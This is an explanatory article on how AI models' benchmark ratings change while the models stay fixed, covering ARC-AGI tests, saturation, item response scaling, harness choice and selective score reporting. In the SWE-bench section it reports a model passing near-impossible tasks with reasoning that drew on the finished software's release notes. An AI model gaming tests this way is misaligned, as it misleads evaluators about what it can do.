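# Re-rating AI models when tests get harder and level schemes are revised

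## What it means to re-rate a model that has not changed

Companies, academics and independent testing groups rate artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly by setting them tests. A rating is any judgment of what a model can do, whether a score, a rank, an estimated ability, or a place on a ladder of named levels. A released model can stay the same for years, but its rating often changes because testers introduce a harder test, re-mark the old one, or redefine a level the model had reached. A re-rating is a change in the rating of a model that has not itself changed.

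The same model can get very different ratings on two tests, as OpenAI's o3 did. In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, published results for the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public the week before. In the foundation's older test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor that had come out a month earlier.

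o3 did not change between the two tests, so its lower score of 2.9% does not mean the model got worse. It might mean that the earlier 53% overstated the model's ability. It might equally reflect the new puzzles' greater difficulty, which was already known, or mean that they test a different ability. Distinguishing between these explanations requires defining some terms.

### What goes into a rating

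A construct is the ability that testers want to measure. Researchers cannot observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so they build a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as its example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. Construct validity is the degree to which such a score supports a claim about the ability.

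Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that most researchers nevertheless report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself.

A score of 2.9% means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. That baseline depends heavily on which people are tested. For ARC-AGI-2, the news site The Decoder reported an average of 60% among 400 participants and 100% for a panel of ten experts. A model scoring 70% would be above human level by the first baseline and below it by the second.

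The harness is the software around a model during a test. It determines what the model remembers, which tools it has and how it is prompted. A coding model is more likely to succeed if its harness lets it run its own program and read the error messages. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that testing an "agent" means testing the model and the harness together.

A criterion is what a system must do to count as having an ability or reaching a level. For example, OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Contracts can depend on such wording. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any OpenAI declaration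 that it has reached AGI.

Some organisations publish a level scheme, an ordered set of named levels with a definition for each. The cut-off is the point on a measure where one level ends and the next begins. If a scheme reserves "expert" for models that score above 90% on a professional exam, the cut-off is 90%, and a model that scores 89% can share a level with one that scores far lower.

### Why tests wear out

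Testers replace tests partly because even good ones saturate, meaning that leading models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the test allows in practice. If the top models tie at a low score, the test has stagnated instead, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Human-level scores don't by themselves show saturation, since models can exceed the human baseline and still differ measurably.

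*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how easy questions are the first to stop distinguishing between models as they improve, because a question that every model answers correctly gives no information about which is better. If all the leading models solve the same 900 questions on a 1,000-question test, only the other 100 can help compare them.

Akhtar and colleagues measure this with a saturation index. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test's leaderboard and divide it by the gap that chance would typically produce. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to chance. They calculate the gap expected from chance using the standard error of each score s, √(s(1−s)/m), where m is the square root of the number of questions. Using the number of questions itself would be more usual,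 but a few very large tests would then dominate the comparison. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, the cut-off for "high" saturation.

That count depends heavily on the index using the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the leader on a 500-question test has 81% and the fifth model 78%. The index is about 0.94, or "very high", but it would be about 0.25, or "low", if all 500 questions counted at full weight. When Akhtar and colleagues gave every question full weight, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same named band. The labels in any level scheme with cut-offs may be similarly unstable.

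Other counts using different measures are also near one half. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that models had scored above 80% on 27 of 52 reasoning benchmarks, and that most of the other 25 dated from 2025. *MMGist* (2026) covers 23,250 questions from 18 tests that combine images and text, and twelve models of varied strength averaged above 90% on 49.7% of those questions. All of these counts predate the models of late 2026, so the share today is probably higher.

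The most consistent predictors in Akhtar and colleagues' data are a test's age and having few questions. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but the sample included only eight private tests, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

When scores approach a test's maximum, the questions that still separate models are often flawed. The coding test SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its change to the code satisfies a set of hidden checks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve reliably. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of them, roughly 82 tasks. Many of the hidden checks rejected correct work, for example because they required a function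 name that the task description never mentioned. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would therefore score about 84%, some three points above the best score. Any higher score would require passing flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software.

OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some of the broken tasks accepted incomplete fixes, so the errors could raise scores as well as lower them.

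Faulty questions also get carried into later tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced wrong answer keys that later benchmarks had copied unchanged. It detected them by comparing the answers of 114 models, since stronger models are less likely to give the answer marked correct when a question is mislabelled. A new test that reuses old questions can therefore be harder because some of its answer keys are wrong.

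Models that tie at a test's ceiling can still differ in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups took questions that the three best earlier models had all solved. They kept only the newer models' correct solutions and had a language model compare the full records of those solutions in pairs. These comparisons predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of an estimate from the saturated scores alone. The method underestimated the abilities of the first reasoning models of early 2025. For now, the usual remedy is still a harder test.

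### Four ways a rating changes while the model stays fixed

Replacing the test is the most visible way to re-rate a model that has not changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described ARC-AGI-1 as saturating and announced a harder version for the following year. The old rating stays true after such a change, as o3's 53% on ARC-AGI-1 does, but people quote a different number.

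Testers can also run the same test under different conditions or re-mark it. The same o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with its reasoning effort set to "low" instead of "medium". At medium effort it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong; leaving them out would have given a score of about 57%. Re-marking can change a score more than this. If testers removed the roughly 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model at 80.9% would score between 77% and 97%, depending on how many of those tasks it had passed.

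A third possibility is that statisticians re-estimate the scale while the answers and marking stay the same. Many researchers convert raw scores into an estimated ability using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Because only the difference between θ and b matters, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero and, for a similar reason, no natural unit, so somebody has to choose both.

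Land and Bikel set the average ability of their models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a model's rating can drop because other models have been added. If newer, stronger models raise the group's average to 0.5 and its standard deviation to 1.2 on the old scale, a model rated 1.0 falls to about 0.4 after a refit, even though its answers have not changed. Holding the difficulty of shared questions fixed from one fit to the next prevents this. This is a form of linking, which means placing scores from two tests on one scale.

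Finally, the definition of a level can change. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work. If the wording were changed to "nearly all", a system that qualified as AGI under the old definition could fall short under the new one on the same evidence.

The lower ARC-AGI-1 score reported for o3 in April 2025 was not a re-rating, because it belonged to a different model from the one tested earlier. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, which scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computing power. The public o3 scored 53% in April 2025. OpenAI had confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the preview, so each kept its own rating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* nevertheless presented the difference in its headline as a fall in one model's score.

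Changes to a rating differ in why they were made, as well as in which part was changed. Criterion refinement is changing a criterion so that it tracks the same construct better, for reasons that do not depend on who has just passed. Goalpost-moving is changing a criterion because of who has met or missed it, without an independent reason. A company moves the goalposts when it loosens a definition to include its own model, and so does a sceptic who tightens one to exclude a model. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) describes how people stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine solves it without full-fledged intelligence.

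### When a low score is a downgrade

A low score on a harder test doesn't have to change our opinion of a model. If we set a to 1 in the formula for ability and treat all the puzzles in each ARC test as equally difficult, o3's score of 53% puts it about 0.1 units above the difficulty of ARC-AGI-1, and its score of 2.9% puts it about 3.5 units below that of ARC-AGI-2. The same ability produces both scores if the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are about 3.6 units harder.

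Downgrading o3 goes further than this, because it means claiming that o3 has less of some ability than people had concluded from the 53%. That claim assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If they measure different abilities, o3 has a separate rating for each, and neither is a reason to revise the other, just as a poor mark in French is no reason to revise a good one in chemistry.

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in the same format and by the same rule, that the puzzles be easy for people and hard for AI. This gives some support to the premise that both tests measure the same ability. But ARC Prize also describes ARC-AGI-2 as adding symbolic interpretation and rules with several interacting parts, which could test that ability more deeply or test a new one.

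Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that such tests measure any single, stable "intelligence". Part of their evidence is that models' ARC scores do not follow their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This is weak evidence against the ARC tests in particular, since there is no obvious reason why scores on a puzzle test should match people's preferences among chatbot answers. Their broader doubt is harder to dismiss, because two tests with the same family name do not necessarily measure the same trait.

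Better evidence would come from many models taking both tests and finishing in a similar order. The April 2025 results offer a little of this. ARC Prize tabulated scores for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, each at two effort settings, and the four runs ranked almost identically on the two tests. But their ARC-AGI-2 scores ranged only from 1.6% to 2.9% of 120 puzzles, so one or two puzzles separated the best run from the worst. A test that is too hard for every model separates them no better than one that is too easy, and ARC Prize considered ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive test at the time.

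## A harder successor test: from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Both ARC tests rest on an idea of intelligence that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person's skill at chess is some evidence of their general abilities, because people use those abilities to learn the game, but the same inference doesn't hold for a chess program, which acquired its skill in another way.

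Chollet instead defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, but one needs fifty games to do so and the other fifty million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, though both would score the same on a test of card-playing skill.

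To test for this, Chollet needed tasks that required little knowledge and that nobody could practise in advance, so he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later known as ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles have 3.3 demonstration pairs on average, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. A solver needs only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, which includes knowing that objects hold together and persist, counting to about ten, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment.

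In one kind of ARC puzzle, an object moves until it touches another. In a miniature example, the first demonstration input is a row of seven cells, with red in position 1, blue in position 6 and black everywhere else. In the output, red is in position 5, so the rule could be "move red four cells to the right". The second demonstration rules that out, because red starts in position 7, with blue in position 4, and moves two cells left to position 5. Both pairs fit the rule "move red towards blue until they touch". The test input is a five-by-five grid with red in the middle of the top row and blue in the middle of the bottom row. The solver has to apply the rule vertically and put red in the fourth row, directly above blue. It must produce the whole output grid, including its size, and gets credit only if every cell is right.

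Chollet thought that people could program a human-level ARC solver, with only a handful of demonstrations, to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-level fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. He based this partly on the fact that people's scores on similar psychometric tests predict their success at other cognitive tasks. But a correlation that holds among people may not hold among machines, an objection he himself raises about chess. He called his claims "highly speculative" and warned that they could fail if ARC had "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

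### Five years of low scores, then a jump

Contestants found a shortcut within a year. In the first public contest, in 2020, 913 teams competed and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for a later test in the series, the winning program ran a brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations. Such a program tries chains of operations, such as reflecting the grid or recolouring the largest object, until one chain turns every demonstration input into its output. With 100 operations, there are about a million chains of up to three steps, and a computer can check them all. There are a trillion chains of six steps, so the method struggles with rules that have many parts.

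Language models did worse than brute force. ARC Prize reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Between those years, developers scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the successor test. The best score by any method was 33% in early 2024, and that year's contest raised it to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own weights on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answers.

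Two weeks after announcing those winners, on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published its results for o3-preview, which OpenAI had not yet released. The foundation tested it on 100 puzzles kept off the public internet. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet intended solvers to have access to those puzzles, and the evaluation puzzles are all different, so o3-preview could not have memorised the evaluation answers from this training. It could still have learned the format and the usual kinds of rule. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

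The runs were also expensive. ARC Prize estimates their cost from the prices of other OpenAI models, and the estimate has changed depending on which model it uses. Chollet and colleagues give $200 per puzzle for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger, while the ARC Prize announcement, after a revision in December 2025, gives $26 and $4,560. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and the foundation removed the 87.5% result after raising its first cost estimate about tenfold. This was also a re-rating, although the model and its answers had not changed.

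ARC Prize's announcement called o3's result a breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks, but denied that o3 was AGI. Even at high compute, the model had failed puzzles that the foundation considered straightforward for people, about 9% of the public set. The announcement said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. The following March, ARC Prize (2025) made this its definition of AGI, describing it as the point at which the gap between human and AI abilities reaches zero. No fixed test can establish that a system meets this definition, because someone may still be able to write another test that is easy for people but hard for the system. The verdict also depends partly on how inventive the test writers are.

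### How ARC Prize built the successor

There is good evidence that ARC Prize planned ARC-AGI-2 before it saw o3-preview's scores. Chollet's 2019 paper included a section on weaknesses and future refinements. The December 2024 announcement dates the start of work on a second version to 2022, and Chollet and colleagues date it to late 2021. Both dates are later recollections, but other evidence doesn't rely on memory. The first human testing session for the new puzzles was in November 2024. Chollet and colleagues also cite *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) for the limitations of ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation released that technical report on 6 December, before the o3 announcement.

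The sources are less consistent about what passing the first test would have shown. In the announcement, ARC Prize said it had repeated "dozens of times this year" that ARC-AGI was not an acid test for AGI. Chollet's 2019 paper had made a stronger but heavily hedged claim, that a system that solved the test at a human level would have something like human fluid intelligence.

ARC-AGI-1's most serious validity flaw is its weakness to brute force. The best single entry in 2020 solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly through versions of brute-force search. A high score could therefore reflect computing power as much as reasoning. For the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed every puzzle that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest.

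Contestants had also gained information about the hidden puzzles from their scores. Organisers used the same 100 puzzles in four contests between 2020 and 2024 and gave contestants roughly 10,000 scores on them. A change that raises a program's score probably suits those particular puzzles, so teams can tune their programs to a test they never see. In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, ARC Prize reports running scores on one hidden set and marks the final entries once, on another.

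ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles were generally easier than its hidden ones, and o3-preview's six-sample run scored 82.8% on the public set against 75.7% on the semi-private one. ARC Prize divided ARC-AGI-2's evaluation puzzles into three sets of 120 so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.

To do this, the foundation needed much better data on people. Its human data for the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in a conference room, and paid them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. It kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, the same number that AI systems get.

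The two-solver rule shows that ordinary people can solve a puzzle, but not that it is easy for them. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle. Suppose eight people try one that only 30% of the population can solve. The chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.7⁸ − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷, or about 74%, so most puzzles of that difficulty would pass.

The rule also explains the 100% often given as the human score on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues say it means that each puzzle was solved by at least two non-expert testers, so no one person needs to have scored 100%. The Decoder instead attributed the figure to a panel of ten experts. The average human score in ARC Prize's launch figures was about 60%. Chollet and colleagues later reported that testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the attempts were grouped by puzzle.

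People found the two tests about equally hard. ARC Prize gives an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from the easier public set, but it suggests that ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for machines without being much harder for people.

This was partly deliberate, because ARC Prize studied where reasoning models went wrong and wrote new puzzles accordingly. Chollet and colleagues describe one in which coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a legend. The solver has to notice this, count the holes in each of the other shapes, and recolour each shape with the legend's colour for that number. In another puzzle, the solver stacks shapes to the left or right depending on the colour of their outlines. Each step is simple, but the rule combines several, so a search through short chains of operations is unlikely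 to find it.

Some of the low scores at launch resulted from designing puzzles around the failures of current models. Removing leaky or brute-forcible puzzles doesn't have this effect. The new puzzles could still be a fair measure of reasoning, but we can't tell from the launch scores alone whether the models lack a general ability or have a few weaknesses on particular kinds of task.

### What changed between 88% and 3%

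ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 to the public the next month. Anyone who remembered 88% for o3 in December and then read 3% in April was comparing two runs that differed in the test, the model and the computing power. The four main results, from ARC Prize's posts, are these:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | 15–20% at most (estimate) |
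| o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| Public o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Public o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |

On ARC-AGI-1, cutting the number of samples lowered o3-preview's score by 11.8 points, and moving to the public model at medium effort lowered it by another 22.7. Switching to ARC-AGI-2 accounts for the remaining 50.1 points. If we change the test first, the large o3-preview run's score falls by roughly 70 points, and the other changes together account for fewer than 20. The test causes most of the drop either way, but its share depends on the order because a score already near zero can't fall much further.

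The 22.7-point difference has several possible causes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public model had less computing power available when it answered. It also handled images and was tuned for chat and product use. The Decoder adds that it was smaller and had a different architecture. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although they are public and it was probably exposed to some indirectly. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each factor contributed.

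o3-preview also never took the full ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize estimated its scores from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles carried over into the new test, and was still waiting for access to the model to run the full test when ARC-AGI-2 came out. OpenAI then released a different model. The estimates may be generous, since the carried-over puzzles were older than the ones ARC Prize wrote with reasoning models in mind. They are consistent with ARC Prize's December 2024 forecast, which put o3 under 30% on the new test even at high compute. ARC Prize also expected a smart person to score over 95% without training, well above the human average it later measured.

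ARC Prize also ran the public o3 at "high" effort but left the results off its leaderboard. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to o3-preview's score, but ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct and that the missing puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. If we count the missing answers as wrong, as ARC Prize did for the seven missing at medium effort, the score is about 30%. The smaller o4-mini got 18% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort, but that was two correct answers out of only 11 returned.

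The 3% itself means little. Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can solve a few puzzles by luck or with a crude rule. The same o3-mini model scored 0.0% in ARC Prize's launch table and 3.0% in the paper's table from May 2025. In that later table, the brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and the public o3 scored 3.0%, a difference of one or two puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, the program scored 17% and o3 scored 53%. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-2 scores could easily miss how much better o3 was than a five-year-old search program.

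### ARC-AGI-2 reaches its own ceiling

Models took about five years to come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, but less than one year on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, and systems without those limits were already scoring higher. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 54% from Poetiq, a start-up that builds software around other companies' models to refine their answers. Early in 2026, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, listed Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3%.

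The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq reached 75% later that December with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but on the public puzzles. Developers can study and train on those puzzles, so scores on them are weaker evidence of progress than scores on the hidden sets.

Contest scores rose sharply the next year. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, which nobody had met in 2024 or 2025. ARC Prize had kept that threshold when it replaced ARC-AGI-1 with the harder test, so a contestant needed a stronger system in 2025 than in 2024 to win the same prize.

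These scores do not all support the same conclusion about the systems. Contestants built their entries specifically for ARC puzzles, and by Chollet's own argument some of the intelligence in such a system belongs to its makers. One model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters (tiny by current standards), scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score. A small specialised model can evidently solve a good share of ARC-AGI-2, so a moderate score is weak evidence of general ability. The commercial models' scores are stronger evidence, since their developers built them for many other purposes, though OpenAI's use of ARC puzzles in training o3-preview shows that general models can have specific practice too.

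The 2026 contest was the last on ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had announced. The foundation had already released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments without stated rules, in March 2026, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal describes ARC-AGI-4 as aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. This could change what is measured more than the move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 did. ARC Prize defined AGI in 2025 by tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but many people may find it hard to invent something new on demand. If so, a model could score badly on ARC-AGI-4 without showing the gap between people and AI that the definition refers to. Finding out would require testing people, as was done for ARC-AGI-2.

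## The same test run or marked differently

A rating can also change when the questions stay the same, because testers run them under new conditions or find mistakes in the answer key. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, is the clearest recent example of conditions changing a score.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player can press five keys, use an undo button or click on a cell, and has to learn what each does by trying it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

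A model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize had ten members of the public play each game for the first time, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the baseline for a level at roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h moves and the model takes a moves, its score for the level is (min(1.15, h/a))². A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The five levels make up 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score for a game, and a model gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish.

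A model that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would therefore score 6.7%. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it struggled even with the tutorials. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize ran these tests on 55 games that it keeps off the public internet. The 25 public games are easier.

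### Two settings and a threefold rise

Reasoning models write out long private working before they reply. In ARC Prize's original set-up, the software passed a model's reply on to its next turn but discarded the private working, so a model could remember an idea only by putting it in the reply. In June 2026 the foundation noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only a move, which left them without notes. It reworded the instructions to state that the reply would carry forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the foundation would not re-run the six models it had already tested, because doing so would cost about $40,000.

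Those six probably include GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July. Some of that improvement may come from the new instructions, and nobody can say how much without running the older model again.

OpenAI thought 7.8% was still strangely low for a model that had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about forty grids before the model lost its earliest moves.

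OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% is not comparable with the official 7.8%, which comes from the harder games. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above a typical person's score.

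OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher number. But ARC Prize found a similar effect itself when it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves in a form that outsiders can't read and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

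| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Under the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to max increased the score by 24 points. Under the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and the model still scored 96.7% with it set to none, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every move, so longer thinking partly makes up for the lost memory. That would also explain why the higher-scoring runs cost less.

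Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did too. Those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The mistake is easy to make from the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column. That column appears to show each model's best result under either harness.

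By December 2026 the choice of harness also affected which model came first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter. The three scores span 31 points under the Standard harness and less than three with the adapter, so ARC-AGI-3 still separates the models under the Standard harness but is saturated with the adapter.

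### What the two numbers measure

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, apart from the minimal software needed to play, because it worried that the human intelligence in a clever harness would count towards the model's score. To test this, it hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from a team at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently helped with particular games but didn't give the model a general ability to learn new ones.

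This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI also uses in its chatbot and coding tool, and neither contains hints about the games. The remaining argument for a common harness is that when each company's model runs with that company's own memory system, a gap between two companies' scores could come from the models or from the memory systems. The Decoder makes a similar point in favour of the Standard harness, describing the test as designed to measure pure model performance.

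But a common harness doesn't treat every model equally either. ARC Prize's trouble with its instructions in June showed that some models wrote useful notes in their replies without prompting, while others kept their thinking private. A harness that saves only replies favors the models that write notes. It also makes the comparison with people unfair, because the human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The scoring formula seems meant to measure whether a model learns a new game as efficiently as a person, and the adapter is the fairer condition for that.

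The Standard score measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar game when its own notes are its only lasting memory. The adapter score measures how well it does with the developer's memory system, which is closer to what customers use. The adapter score is therefore more useful for choosing a product, while the Standard score is more useful for judging which company has trained the better model, though differences in note-taking still affect it. ARC Prize now reports both and labels the harness, because the two "answer different evaluation questions". Keeping the older condition also kept the new scores comparable with earlier ones.

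### Choosing which run to report

A model can have many scores on one test, so whoever publishes a score has some room to choose. A draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort. The published version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, which matches the run at high effort.

Other figures changed after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five changed results. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking test doubled because the new figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Two changes favoured a competitor by raising Anthropic's scores on a medical test.

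Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs a test under different conditions until the number improves. Picking the best run inflates a score even if the conditions stay the same. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and a company reports the best of five runs, the published score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The archived copies don't prove that OpenAI did this. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Without such explanations, outsiders can't tell whether a company corrected an error or chose a more favourable score.

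### Errors in the test itself

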